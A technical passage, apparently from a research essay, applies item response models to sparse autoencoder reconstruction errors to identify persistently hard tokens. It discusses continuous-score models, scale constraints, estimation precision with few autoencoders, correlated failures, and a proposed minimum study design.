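The errors on tokens A and B fall by the same proportion, with B's always three times A's. Token C starts out easier than B and ends up harder.

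With a pass mark of 0.25, every SAE passes on A. The usual way to estimate A's difficulty is maximum likelihood, which looks for the value that makes the observed results most probable. The probability of four passes is

$$\prod_{i=1}^{4} \sigma(\theta_i - b_A)$$

Every factor grows as $b_A$ falls, so no finite value maximizes the likelihood and the estimate diverges to minus infinity. For C, on which every SAE fails, the estimate diverges to plus infinity. Only B remains, and one token is not enough to place four SAEs on a scale.

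Software often returns finite estimates anyway, because it assumes a prior distribution for difficulty. Rodriguez and colleagues, for example, assume a normal distribution. For tokens like A and C, the estimate then depends mostly on how strong the prior is. A ceiling makes C's difficulty even harder to estimate, because four failures fit an infinite difficulty and a ceiling of zero equally well.

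Which token is hardest also depends on the pass mark. At 0.25, it is C. At 0.5, every SAE passes on C as well as A, so B is the hardest of the three. Neither pass mark shows that A's error fell by nearly two thirds while C's barely changed, which is the most important fact in the table for a study of persistent difficulty.

### An additive model for log error

A model of the errors themselves avoids these problems. The simplest candidate has one term for each token and one for each SAE:

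$$\log E_{ij} = b_j - \theta_i + \varepsilon_{ij}$$

Here $E_{ij}$ is the relative error of SAE $i$ on token $j$, and $\varepsilon_{ij}$ is a residual with mean zero. The model has the same structure as the Rasch model, with $-\log E_{ij}$ in place of the log odds. Taking exponentials gives $E_{ij} = e^{b_j} e^{-\theta_i} e^{\varepsilon_{ij}}$, so each token multiplies the error by one factor and each SAE by another. A token that is one unit more difficult has about 2.7 times the error on every SAE. The R package *lsirm12pl* (2022) fits a similar model to continuous scores, with a respondent term, an item term, normal noise and a respondent-item interaction term, which one would leave out here. The additive model is still only a proposal for SAE errors.

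With the average ability set to zero and no missing results, the least-squares estimates are averages. A token's difficulty is its mean log error across the SAEs, and an SAE's ability is how far its mean log error lies below the overall mean. For tokens A and B, this gives the four SAEs abilities of −0.52, −0.17, 0.17 and 0.52. The difficulties are −2.13 for A and −1.04 for B, which differ by 1.10, the logarithm of 3. The model fits these errors exactly, and A now has a finite difficulty even though every SAE scored a pass on it.

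In a real table with thousands of tokens, one unusual token would hardly affect the abilities, so it is reasonable to keep these values when adding C. Its mean log error is −0.94, slightly above B's. From that difficulty, the model predicts the following errors:

| Token C | SAE 1 | SAE 2 | SAE 3 | SAE 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted error | 0.66 | 0.46 | 0.33 | 0.23 |
| Actual error | 0.40 | 0.39 | 0.385 | 0.38 |

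B and C have almost the same estimated difficulty. The difficulties are computed from each token's average log error and rank the tokens the same way. The residuals add new information. They change sign between the second and third SAEs and are largest at the two ends, as they would be for a token with an unusually flat curve.

Replacing the logarithm with another scale would not make an additive model fit both B and C. An additive model must satisfy a condition that Stanford AIMS Lab describes, called single cancellation, which requires the order of the tokens to be the same for every SAE. The narrowest SAE has more error on B than on C, and the reverse is true for the widest. No transformation that preserves order can remove this reversal.

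Smaller departures from additivity do depend on the scale. If one scores each token by the log odds of the variance recovered, $\log\frac{1-E}{E}$, then A improves by 1.20 from the narrowest SAE to the widest and B by 1.73, so two tokens that are exactly parallel in log error seem to differ in discrimination. To tell whether a departure comes from the scale or from a failure of additivity, Stanford AIMS Lab suggests letting the data determine the scale through isotonic regression, which keeps the difference between ability and difficulty but replaces the logistic curve with whatever rising curve fits best. If the model still misfits by more than noise would produce, that is evidence against additivity itself. A study of hard tokens should run this check before interpreting small differences in discrimination.

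### Other models for continuous scores

Psychometricians have developed several other models for continuous responses, most of them for scores between 0 and 1. The share of variance recovered, $1-E$, can fall outside this range because it is negative when the error is larger than the activation, as happens when the reconstruction's norm is far too large. The score $s = 1/(1+E)$ is always between 0 and 1, and its log odds, $\log\frac{s}{1-s}$, equal $-\log E$.

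This makes the additive model a special case of the oldest continuous model, which Fumiko Samejima published in the 1970s. Samejima had earlier written a model for answers graded in several categories, comparable to using several pass marks at once. According to *An Extended Two-Parameter Logistic Item Response Model to Handle Continuous Responses*, the continuous version results from letting the number of categories grow to infinity. It assumes that the log odds of the score, $z_{ij}$, follow a normal distribution. One way to write it, with the three item parameters that *Unsupervised Anomaly Detection Ensembles using Item Response Theory* (2021) lists, is

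$$\gamma_j z_{ij} = \theta_i - \beta_j + \varepsilon_{ij}, \qquad \varepsilon_{ij} \sim N(0,\, 1/\alpha_j^2)$$

Here $\beta_j$ is the difficulty, $\alpha_j$ the discrimination and $\gamma_j$ a scaling coefficient. Setting every $\gamma_j$ to 1 and giving all tokens the same $\alpha_j$ reduces the model to the additive model for log error.

The name "discrimination" is misleading for $\alpha_j$ here, because $\alpha_j$ measures how precisely a score determines the respondent's ability, while $1/\gamma_j$ measures how far the score moves as ability rises. In pass-or-fail models, a single parameter measures both. Token C has a tiny slope but almost no noise, so its $\alpha_j$ would be high. To find tokens that fail to improve, a researcher should therefore look for a large $\gamma_j$.

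Samejima's model cannot use scores of exactly 0 or 1 because their log odds are infinite. As *Continuous Rating Scale Analytics (CoRSA)* explains, researchers must first move such scores away from the boundary. Fitting also stops if $\alpha_j$ or $\gamma_j$ turns negative, so *Unsupervised Anomaly Detection Ensembles* removes items with negative discrimination beforehand. *Comprehensive Algorithm Portfolio Evaluation using Item Response Theory* (2023) notes that a standard fitting method considers only positive discrimination values. For SAEs, removing these items would discard the tokens on which wider SAEs do worse, and those deserve a closer look.

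Beta models use a distribution that is confined to the range between 0 and 1. Truong, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Scaling Laws*, give the score a Beta distribution whose mean is the two-parameter curve:

$$s_{ij} \sim \text{Beta}\big(\phi\mu_{ij},\ \phi(1-\mu_{ij})\big), \qquad \mu_{ij} = \sigma\big(a_j(\theta_i - b_j)\big)$$

A larger $\phi$ means less scatter around the mean. In simulations with very little noise, this model needed far fewer respondents than a pass-or-fail model to recover the difficulties.

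β³-IRT, the version that Tambon and colleagues used, is less suitable for SAEs. It restricts ability and difficulty to values between 0 and 1, which *The interactive reading task* criticises as inconsistent with the usual assumptions. That objection is partly about the choice of scale, since converting ability and difficulty to log odds turns the mean back into the two-parameter curve. A more serious problem is that β³-IRT has no separate $\phi$. Its discrimination controls both the slope and the scatter, so a token with middling scores and a flat curve must also have widely scattered scores. The model therefore cannot represent token C, which has middling scores and a flat curve but almost no scatter.

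Takayama and Shimizu (2026), in *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models*, avoid choosing a distribution at all. Their fractional-response method assumes only that the average score follows the two-parameter curve. It then chooses the parameters that minimise

$$-\sum_{i,j} \big[\, s_{ij}\log\mu_{ij} + (1-s_{ij})\log(1-\mu_{ij}) \,\big]$$

For scores of 0 and 1, this is the ordinary criterion for pass-or-fail data. It also works for values in between, because its derivative with respect to $a_j(\theta_i-b_j)$ is $\mu_{ij}-s_{ij}$, which averages to zero whenever the curve for the mean is correct, however the scores scatter around it. Scores of exactly 0 or 1 cause no trouble. The criterion is not a true likelihood, so the usual formulas for uncertainty don't apply, and Takayama and Shimizu instead estimate uncertainty from how the results vary across respondents.

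They applied the method to MMLU, a benchmark of 14,042 multiple-choice questions, using results from about 6,500 language models. For 3,697 of the questions, the best estimate of discrimination was zero. A question with zero discrimination has a flat curve that never crosses the halfway point, so its difficulty is undefined. The method does not allow negative slopes, so the 3,697 probably include questions on which more capable models did worse. Flat items were most common in subjects such as high school mathematics, where they made up 121 of 270 questions. If flat tokens are as common among SAE errors, a ranking by difficulty alone would leave out many of the tokens that matter most.

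Flat items also have little influence on the abilities, because in the two-parameter model a respondent's ability depends on its average score weighted by each item's discrimination. An SAE could therefore have a high ability even if it reconstructs every flat token badly.

The heteroskedastic normal model of Balkır, Pernthaller and colleagues (2026), in *Confident Rankings with Fewer Items*, is simpler. "Heteroskedastic" means that the amount of noise varies:

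$$s_{ij} \sim N\big(\mu_{ij},\ k\,\mu_{ij}(1-\mu_{ij})\big), \qquad \mu_{ij} = \sigma(\theta_i - b_j)$$

The noise is greatest for scores near 0.5 and shrinks towards both ends, as it does for pass-or-fail results. With $k=1$ the scores are as noisy as passes and fails, and a smaller $k$ means that they are more precise. Balkır and colleagues designed the model for ranking language models on tasks such as translation and summarisation. They estimate an item's difficulty directly from its average score $\bar{s}_j$:

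$$b_j = \log\frac{1-\bar{s}_j}{\bar{s}_j}$$

Applying this formula to the variance recovered in the invented example gives difficulties of −1.92 for A, −0.48 for B and −0.45 for C, so B and C are again almost tied. The model cannot describe C's flat curve because $k$ is the same for all items. The formula also gives an infinite difficulty when the average score is exactly 0 or 1, although this is rare with continuous scores.

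For SAE errors, modelling log error with a separate slope for each token seems the best starting point. This model allows errors larger than the activation, and one can fit it with ordinary regression once the abilities are known. Its weakness is that a fall in error from 0.001 to 0.0001 counts as much as a fall from 0.5 to 0.05. The fractional-response method gives such small errors very little weight, so it is a useful check. If both methods classify a token as flat, the choice of scale is unlikely to be the reason.

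### Three meanings of "persistently hard"

Adding a slope and a floor to the log-error model gives

$$E_{ij} = f_j + e^{\,b_j - a_j\theta_i}$$

with the residual left out. The floor $f_j$ is the error that remains however able the SAE becomes, so a high floor on error is the same as a low ceiling on the score. Here $b_j$ describes only the part of the error that a better SAE can remove.

The formula resembles a scaling law for a single token. Truong and colleagues found that the estimated ability of language models rises roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of the computing power used to train them. If the ability of SAEs rises in the same way with the logarithm of width $n$, then

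$$E_j(n) = f_j + K_j\, n^{-a_j\alpha}$$

where $\alpha$ is a constant that all tokens share. This is a power law plus a constant, the form that Gao and colleagues fitted to the average error. Difficulty sets the height of the power law through $K_j$, discrimination sets how fast it falls, and the ceiling sets the constant. Each of the three can keep a token's error high over the range of widths that researchers have tested.

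Token B is hard because its difficulty parameter is high. Its error is always three times A's, so it would stay near the top of any list of hard tokens. But as the SAE gets wider, B's error falls by the same proportion as A's, and a wide enough SAE will reduce it below any chosen level.

The table measures an SAE's progress by its error on token A. Token C fits either of the other explanations. If C has no floor, the best estimate of its discrimination is about 0.05, compared with 1 for A and B. If its discrimination is 1, its error has a floor of about 0.37, and the part above the floor is only 0.15 times A's error. Both versions reproduce all four of C's errors to within 0.002, but they predict different errors for wider SAEs.

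| Explanation for token C | A's error is 0.07 (SAE 4) | A's error is 0.01 | A's error is 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| High difficulty only | 0.23 | 0.03 | 0.003 |
| Low discrimination | 0.38 | 0.35 | 0.31 |
| Low ceiling | 0.38 | 0.37 | 0.37 |

High difficulty alone can't explain C's actual error of 0.38 in the first column. Low discrimination and a low ceiling are much harder to tell apart, because their predictions differ by less than 0.03 even when A's error has fallen to a seventh of its present value. With low discrimination, C would eventually pass the 0.25 mark, but only after about 25 more width steps of the size used in the example, which anyone with a limited budget is unlikely to reach.

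A difficulty estimate for a token like C is close to meaningless on its own. Under the low-discrimination explanation, an SAE needs an ability of 9.2 to reach an error of 0.25 on C, far above the abilities of the four SAEs, which lie between −0.52 and 0.52. To reach an error of 0.5, it needs an ability of only −5.3, far below theirs. For B, the required ability falls only from 0.35 to −0.34 between the same two targets. If C has a floor instead, the removable part of its error is smaller than A's, which makes C the easiest of the three tokens by difficulty. A study that reports difficulties should therefore also report slopes and floors.

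C could also have a high difficulty. If its score has a lower limit of about 0.6, as in the four-parameter model, all four SAEs may be too narrow to exceed it. The error would stay near 0.38 until an SAE was wide enough to devote a direction to whatever C contains, and would then drop. The four errors don't rule this out, but testing wider SAEs could distinguish it from a low ceiling, which would keep the error high even as width increased.

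Gao and colleagues measured scaling exponents for random vectors and for GPT-2 small activations. Their results imply that a token whose activation consisted mostly of such noise would have a discrimination of about 0.15 relative to an ordinary token. The constant in their scaling law could therefore reflect true floors on some tokens, very low slopes on others, or a mixture. Training a wider SAE of the same design is a sensible response to high difficulty, but it would help little with low discrimination and not at all with a true floor.

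## Estimating difficulty from a few related autoencoders

A study of hard tokens would have many tokens but few SAEs. Running twelve SAEs on 200,000 tokens produces 2.4 million scores, but only twelve of them give direct evidence about any one token's difficulty. Adding tokens doesn't solve this, because each new token has its own difficulty and slope to estimate. Psychometricians designed their standard methods for the opposite case, such as school exams, which usually have thousands of pupils and a few dozen questions.

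### Two constraints on the scale

The scores alone do not determine the scale on which ability and difficulty lie. In the log-error model with a separate slope for each token, the predicted log error of SAE $i$ on token $j$ is $b_j - a_j\theta_i$. Pick any number $m$ and any positive number $s$, and set

$$\theta_i^* = \frac{\theta_i - m}{s}, \qquad a_j^* = s\,a_j, \qquad b_j^* = b_j - a_j m$$

Then $b_j^* - a_j^*\theta_i^* = b_j - a_j m - a_j(\theta_i - m) = b_j - a_j\theta_i$, so every prediction stays the same. Takayama and Shimizu give the equivalent transformation for the two-parameter model. Infinitely many sets of values therefore fit equally well, and the researcher must choose one by imposing two constraints, one for the zero point and one for the unit. Researchers commonly give the abilities a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one. The additive model needs only the first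 constraint, because fixing every slope at 1 already sets the unit.

The choice of zero point can change which token counts as harder. In this model, $b_j$ is the predicted log error of an SAE with an ability of zero, and moving the zero point shifts $b_j$ more for steep tokens than for flat ones. Of the invented tokens in the previous section, B is harder than C if the zero point is at the narrowest SAE, but easier if it is at the widest.

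Writing the curve as $a_j(\theta_i - b_j)$ avoids the reversal, but the difficulty $b_j$ then means little for a token whose curve is nearly flat. Takayama and Shimizu warn that one such item can dominate the average for a whole subject. It is safer to report each token's predicted error for a named reference SAE, such as one with 131,000 directions and an L0 of 50.

### Precision comes from the number of SAEs

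Suppose that the abilities are known exactly and average zero, and that the residuals are independent with standard deviation $\sigma$. Estimating a token's difficulty and slope is then an ordinary regression on $N$ points, one for each SAE, and the standard errors are

$$\text{SE}(b_j) = \frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{N}}, \qquad \text{SE}(a_j) = \frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{N}\,s_\theta}$$

where $s_\theta$ is the standard deviation of the abilities. The number of tokens appears in neither formula. Take twelve SAEs, a $\sigma$ of 0.3 for illustration, and abilities as spread out as in the invented example, where $s_\theta$ is about 0.39. The standard error is 0.09 for difficulty, which means about 9 percent of the token's reconstruction error. For the slope it is 0.22, on a scale where an ordinary token has a slope of 1.

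A study of persistent difficulty searches many tokens for those with the flattest slopes. If all 200,000 tokens had a slope of exactly 1, about 2,500 would get an estimate below 0.5 by chance. A list of the flattest tokens could therefore consist entirely of estimation errors.

By the second formula, doubling the spread of the abilities halves the standard error of the slope. Achieving the same reduction by adding SAEs of the same kind would take 48 SAEs in total instead of twelve. It can therefore be worth including a deliberately weak SAE to widen the spread.

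Takayama and Shimizu's simulations, which estimate abilities and item parameters together, show the same square-root pattern. With 100 items and between 25 and 1,000 respondents, the uncertainty of the item parameters fell roughly in proportion to $1/\sqrt{N}$, where $N$ is the number of respondents, while the uncertainty of the abilities fell with the square root of the number of items. Adding 50 respondents with continuous scores to 100 with pass-or-fail results reduced item uncertainty slightly more than adding another 100 with pass-or-fail results. Even the smallest simulation had about twice as many respondents as a typical set of SAEs. Querying the same language model again may reduce noise but does not add a respondent, as Takayama and Shimizu point out, and rerunning an SAE does neither.

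### When more tokens don't correct the error

When the number of unknowns grows with the amount of data, maximum likelihood can converge on the wrong answer, so some estimates stay wrong no matter how many tokens a study includes. Statisticians call this the incidental-parameters problem, which Jerzy Neyman and Elizabeth Scott described in 1948.

With two SAEs and a pass-or-fail Rasch model, fitting abilities and difficulties together by maximum likelihood doubles the estimated gap between the SAEs' abilities. Tokens that both SAEs pass, or that both fail, carry no information about which SAE has higher ability. On a token that exactly one of them passes, the maximum-likelihood difficulty lies halfway between the two abilities, so the fitted probability that the first SAE is the one that passes is $\sigma\big((\theta_1-\theta_2)/2\big)$, where $\sigma$ is the logistic function. The true probability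 is $\sigma(\theta_1-\theta_2)$. Maximum likelihood matches the fitted probability to the observed frequency, so it has to double the gap to offset the division by two. Adding more tokens does not correct this. With twelve SAEs, the estimated gap is only about 12/11 of the true one.

In the additive model for log error, the ability estimates do not have this bias because they are simple averages, but maximum likelihood still underestimates the noise variance $\sigma^2$. With twelve SAEs, the estimate is too low by a twelfth, or by a sixth if each token also has its own slope, so standard errors are too small unless they are corrected for the number of fitted parameters.

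The usual solution is to average over a distribution of the numerous parameters instead of estimating each one. *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?* (Paquin and Jain, 2026) did this for the abilities of 1,000 language models, and most item response software also averages over respondents. A study of SAEs should do the reverse, treating the token parameters as draws from a distribution and the few abilities as fixed unknowns.

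### How many respondents are enough?

To study the mismatch between exam methods and AI data, Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, took item parameters and ability distributions from six widely used language-model benchmarks and simulated tables of results under three common item response models. Across 18,000 conditions, they compared four estimators: marginal maximum likelihood, Markov chain Monte Carlo (which draws many plausible sets of parameter values), variational inference (which approximates the distribution of those values faster) and a neural network. The classical estimators could become infeasible on large benchmarks. The scalable ones could produce unreliable rankings and item-level conclusions when there were few language models or their abilities were not normally distributed.

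A sample of a dozen SAEs has two problems: it is small, and the SAEs' abilities are likely to cluster by width and L0. Jiang and colleagues advise making trust in a fitted model depend on sample size and diagnostics. A cutoff for language models would not transfer directly to SAEs. Continuous scores reduce the number of SAEs needed because they carry more information than passes and fails, but SAEs from one release may resemble each other more than language models from different companies do, which would increase the number needed.

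Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026) were more optimistic, concluding in *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* that 12 language models were enough for stable difficulties. They chose models with 1.7 billion to 397 billion parameters to cover a wide range of ability, and ran each one several times on every question. To test stability on 21 benchmarks, they removed one model at a time, fitted the Rasch model to the other 11, and correlated the new difficulties with the originals. The average correlation was at least 0.972 on every benchmark, and the lowest single correlation was 0.914.

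This test is much easier to pass than it looks, because the two fits share 11 of their 12 models. If questions had no stable difficulty and each model's score on each question were independent noise, a question's average over 12 models would still correlate with its average over 11 of them at $\sqrt{11/12}$, or about 0.957. If each model's scores instead combined a shared difficulty with independent noise of the same size for every model, Sun and colleagues' overall average of 0.993 would correspond to a correlation of about 0.72 between two separate groups of six models. Their lowest benchmark average, 0.972, would correspond to about 0.22. These conversions are rough, since the 12 models differ greatly in ability and a fitted difficulty is not quite an average, but they suggest that the test mainly rules out dependence on any single model.

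Sun and colleagues also confirmed before fitting that few models or questions had extreme success rates, and that stronger models rarely did worse than weaker ones on the same question. After fitting, they checked that the sampling algorithm had converged. Even if a fit passes all these checks, the estimated difficulties could change with a different dozen models.

Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating LLM Grading Ability and Response Difficulty in Automatic Short Answer Grading*, ran the stricter test on a group of similar size. They had 17 language models grade students' short answers and treated each answer as an item. Then they split the models at random into two groups, estimated difficulties from each group, and repeated the process ten times. The two sets of difficulties correlated at 0.79 on both datasets, while abilities estimated from separate halves of the student answers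 correlated at 0.99. This difference is expected when a table has many items and few respondents.

Larger collections of models give far more consistent difficulty estimates. Paquin and Jain divided their 1,000 models into two groups of 500, and the MMLU question difficulties estimated from each group correlated at 0.992. *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (Kordi, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) estimated difficulties from thousands of models and found almost the same ranking with only a quarter of them.

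| Study | Respondents | Comparison | Correlation of difficulties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cong and colleagues | 17 | Two separate halves | 0.79 |
| Sun and colleagues | 12 | 11 of the models against all 12 | 0.97 to 0.999 (average for each benchmark) |
| Paquin and Jain | 1,000 | Two separate halves | 0.992 |
| Kordi and colleagues | 4,354 to 5,870 | 25 to 75 percent of the models against all | 0.998 to 1.000 (ranks) |

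Cong and colleagues' result is the best guide to how reliable difficulty estimates from a dozen or so SAEs might be. Applying the Spearman–Brown formula, a standard correction for combining two halves, to 0.79 gives a reliability of $2(0.79)/(1+0.79)$, or 0.88, for the full set of 17. That is good enough to compare groups of tokens, but leaves a lot of doubt about whether any particular token belongs in the hardest one percent.

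### Slopes are harder to reproduce than difficulties

A token's slope is needed to tell whether it is merely difficult or fails to improve, and slope estimates have been less reliable than difficulty estimates. Kordi and colleagues tried models with two, three and four parameters per question before settling on the Rasch model. The richer models often gave unstable or odd results because different parameters could explain the same poor performance. With four parameters, the questions that no language model could answer ended up near the middle of the difficulty scale, presumably because the fit gave them a low ceiling instead of a high difficulty. The same could happen to a token on which every SAE fails. These problems arose with thousands of respondents, so a larger sample would not necessarily have helped.

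Sun and colleagues compared the Rasch and two-parameter models using the Bayesian information criterion, which rewards fit and penalises extra parameters. The Rasch model scored better on 21 of 25 benchmarks. On the other four, the two-parameter fits showed signs of estimation problems. For one set of exam questions, the sampler reported 983 numerical failures, compared with none for the Rasch model. With only 12 models answering each question, the Rasch model's better scores are weak evidence that the questions have equal slopes. There may be too little data to justify estimating a separate slope for each question.

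In *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026) had enough respondents to estimate slopes, but their estimates were also unstable, in this case across languages. They gave about 100 language models the same questions in several languages and fitted each language separately. On MGSM, one of their two benchmarks, which has 250 mathematics problems in 11 languages, difficulty had an average rank correlation of about 0.5 between languages, but the correlation for discrimination (the slope) was only about 0.10. Having too few models does not explain this, because estimates from two separate groups of models agreed strongly within a language. Translating a question apparently changes how well it separates strong models from weak ones, even when it stays roughly as hard.

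Slopes may be easier to estimate with SAEs than with pass-or-fail questions. Log error is continuous, so each score gives more information about the slope than a pass or a fail would, and a study can choose SAEs with a wide spread of abilities. But if a token's slope depends on its setting as much as a question's slope depends on its language, a token that is flat at one layer or in one phrasing may not be flat in another. A study should measure this before describing flatness as a property of a word or topic.

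### SAEs that fail together

The formula $\sigma/\sqrt{N}$ assumes that the SAEs' residuals are independent. SAEs in a released set usually share their training data, their design and the code that trained them, and those that serve as respondents on the same items also share a layer. If one of them reconstructs a token unusually badly for its ability, the others may well do the same. Suppose that the residuals of any two SAEs have a correlation of $\rho$ across tokens. Then $N$ SAEs determine a token's difficulty only as precisely as

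$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{N}{1+(N-1)\rho}$$

independent ones would. With $\rho = 0.3$, twelve SAEs are worth 2.8. An unlimited supply of them would be worth only $1/\rho$, or 3.3.

Language models have the same problem. Paquin and Jain's 1,000 models included only 869 distinct checkpoints and 50 combinations of base family and size. They consider this overlap harmless for item difficulties because they have so many models, but not for statistics that count models. Their argument about item difficulties would not apply to a dozen SAEs.

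Worse, a study that uses only one family of SAEs cannot measure $\rho$. Whatever all its SAEs have in common on a token becomes part of that token's estimated difficulty and does not appear in the residuals. For example, Delisle and Tan found that most of the difficulty of Qwen-2.5-7B's massive tokens came from how the SAEs were trained. A split-half test on a hundred standard SAEs could have shown excellent agreement about those tokens because the SAEs shared a training method. In the extreme case, the SAEs differ only in their random seed. Comparing them shows how much random variation in training affects a token's score, but not whether the token would be hard for another method.

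Shared failures can also distort slopes. If the three widest SAEs come from one training run with nested widths, or were trained on the same batch of data, they may share a chance error on some token. That token's slope will then look flatter or steeper than it is, even though three seemingly separate scores agree.

### Tokens from the same passage

Neighbouring tokens share a topic, an author and much of their context, so their residuals are probably related too. Psychometricians face this when several exam questions refer to the same reading passage, and they call such a group a testlet. Cong and colleagues add a testlet term to the Rasch model because many of their student answers respond to the same question:

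$$P(Y_{ij}=1) = \sigma\big(\theta_i - b_j + u_{i,t(j)}\big)$$

Here $t(j)$ is the group that item $j$ belongs to, and $u_{i,t(j)}$ is how much better or worse respondent $i$ does on that group than its overall ability would predict. For SAEs, the group would be the document. For example, an SAE trained on little computer code might do worse on every token of a program.

This dependence has little effect on the estimated difficulty of a single token, which depends mainly on the SAEs, but it matters much more for conclusions about groups of tokens, such as whether rare words are harder. Suppose that 200,000 tokens come from 200 documents of 1,000 tokens each, and that the difficulties of two tokens in the same document have a correlation of 0.05. An average over those tokens is only as precise as an average over about 3,900 independent ones. Taking 100 tokens from each of 2,000 documents instead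 raises this to about 34,000 with no extra computation.

Paquin and Jain tested whether nine features of a question's text predict difficulty differently in scientific and other MMLU subjects. When they treated the 14,042 questions as independent, they found significant differences for five features. But the questions belong to 57 subjects, and Paquin and Jain put the effective sample size closer to 57 than to 14,042. When they allowed for dependence within subjects, two differences were significant under one method and only one under a second method, which resampled whole subjects. A study of tokens should likewise resample whole documents, drawing them at random with replacement and repeating the full analysis on each new sample.

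### Borrowing strength from the other tokens

The large number of tokens does help with estimating how much slopes vary in general. A hierarchical prior uses this information by treating each token's slope as a draw from a distribution whose mean and spread are estimated from the data. Suppose that the estimated slopes have a variance of 0.09, of which 0.05 is sampling error. The true slopes then have a variance of 0.04, and the best estimate shrinks each token's deviation from the mean to $0.04/(0.04+0.05)$, or 44 percent, of its original size. If the mean is 1, a token with a raw slope of 0.3 gets an adjusted slope of 0.69. Most of the 2,500 tokens that looked flat by chance in the earlier example would drop off the list.

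A normal prior makes extreme slopes improbable, so it pulls all of them towards the mean. If a small, distinct group of tokens really has slopes near zero, this shrinkage will hide some of the tokens that the study is meant to find. A prior with heavier tails, or a mixture with one component for ordinary slopes and another for slopes near zero, would be safer. Sun and colleagues tried hierarchical priors on ability and difficulty and got nearly the same values as with fixed priors, but they did not need to identify unusual slopes.

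Width offers a different kind of help. Researchers know each SAE's width and L0 exactly, whereas nobody knows in advance how able a language model is. One can therefore replace the estimated ability with these two quantities:

$$\log E_{ij} = b_j - a_j \log_2\frac{n_i}{n_0} - c_j \log_2\frac{L_i}{L_0^{\text{ref}}} + \varepsilon_{ij}$$

Here $n_i$ and $L_i$ are the width and L0 of SAE $i$, and $n_0$ and $L_0^{\text{ref}}$ are those of the reference SAE. This parameterization removes the arbitrary scale, since $b_j$ is now the log error at the reference SAE and $a_j$ is the fall in log error for each doubling of width. Studies that use the same reference can therefore compare their numbers. The parameterization also separates tokens that need a wider SAE from tokens that need more active directions, which a single ability would mix together. Its weakness is that it assumes log error falls linearly,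 which a researcher can check by also fitting free abilities and plotting them against log width.

### A minimum design

The following set of 20 SAEs, all at one layer of one model, would be about the smallest that could support claims about individual tokens. This is a judgement based on the calculations above, and no one appears to have tested it.

| Group | Number | Composition | What it is for |
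|---|---|---|---|
| Main grid | 12 | Four widths from 16K to 1M, at three L0s each | Estimating difficulty and the two slopes |
| Second method | 4 | The same four widths at the middle L0, with a different design and different training data | Detecting failures that one training method shares |
| Extra seeds | 4 | Two more copies of the narrowest and of the widest SAE in the grid, at the middle L0 | Measuring the effect of luck in training |

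Gemma Scope 2 already provides the main grid and a few extra seeds. A researcher would have to train the rest, preferably on one of the smaller models. Three seeds at each end of the range are too few to measure the noise on a single token, but pooling over 200,000 tokens gives a precise estimate of the average noise. Before fitting, the researcher should average the scores of each set of three seeds so that the set counts as one respondent.

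The most informative fit check is a split-half correlation, reported separately for difficulty and for slope. Each half should contain a full range of widths, because slopes estimated from only narrow SAEs would be very imprecise. The correlation should be computed once between two halves of the main grid and once between the main grid and the SAEs trained with the second method. If the first correlation is much higher than the second, much of the apparent difficulty is specific to the training method.

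A second check is to predict the scores of an SAE left out of the fit. Kordi and colleagues did a simple version with two newer language models, whose accuracy fell steadily from the easiest group of questions to the hardest. With SAEs, one can estimate the held-out SAE's ability from half of the documents and predict its error on every token in the other half. The test should include a baseline that uses only each token's average log error. If separate slopes don't improve on the baseline, there is no good evidence that tokens differ in slope. The hardest and most relevant version holds out the widest SAE, because a claim of persistent difficulty is a prediction about SAEs wider than those in the fit.

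For each token, the report should also give the share of SAE pairs in which the more able SAE does worse. Sun and colleagues required this share to average no more than 0.3. The report should list tokens with a much higher share separately, since they may have negative slopes. To test how well the model recovers the difficulties, one can generate artificial scores from the fitted model and fit the model again to those scores. Cong and colleagues obtained a correlation of 0.90 this way. Such a simulation assumes that the model is correct, so its results are optimistic. It should include correlated residuals if the real SAEs have them.

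For individual tokens, the simplest safeguard is to count a token as flat only if both methods give it a low slope. In the earlier example, where every token had a true slope of 1, twelve SAEs produced about 2,500 tokens with an estimated slope below 0.5. If the four SAEs of the second method had the same noise and spread of abilities, and their residuals were independent of the first group's, only about 250 tokens would fall below 0.5 in both. Researchers who found 5,000 such tokens could be fairly confident that most were flat for a reason other than chance.

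## Whether the same tokens stay hard

If difficulty is a property of the token, the difficulty ranking of tokens should stay the same when the SAEs used to measure it change, and also under some changes to the activations, such as reading them at a different layer. Published work has tested some of these changes much more than others.

| What changes | Why the ranking might not survive | Published comparisons |
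|---|---|---|
| Width | Some tokens improve faster than others | Individual tokens, at one layer of one model |
| Random seed | Luck decides which directions an SAE learns | Averages over all tokens |
| Sparsity | Some tokens need many directions at once | None for individual tokens |
| SAE design | Some designs give certain tokens more directions | Averages for groups of tokens |
| Training data | A phrase may be hard only because the SAEs rarely saw it | Averages for groups of tokens |
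| Layer | The model changes its representation of a token as it processes it | Individual tokens, for splice loss |
| Language model | Another model may represent the same text differently | Averages for groups of tokens |

None of these comparisons used an item response model. A further search of preprints in late 2026 found no study that fits one to SAE errors, though it may have missed work that uses other terms.

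The obvious measure of stability is the correlation between two sets of difficulties, for example one from TopK SAEs and one from JumpReLU SAEs. Noise lowers this correlation even when the true difficulties are identical. A standard correction divides it by the reliabilities of the two sets:

$$\rho_{AB} = \frac{r_{AB}}{\sqrt{r_{AA}\,r_{BB}}}$$

Here $r_{AB}$ is the observed correlation, and $r_{AA}$ and $r_{BB}$ are the reliabilities, which measure how well each type of SAE agrees with other SAEs of its own type. If the observed correlation is 0.6 and both reliabilities are 0.8, the corrected correlation is 0.75.

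The hardest tokens can differ a lot between two sets of difficulties even when the sets are highly correlated. If the difficulties are normally distributed and have a correlation of 0.9, only slightly more than half of the hardest 1 percent in one set are also in the hardest 1 percent of the other. A study of persistently hard tokens should report this overlap as well as the correlation.

### Wider SAEs at the same layer

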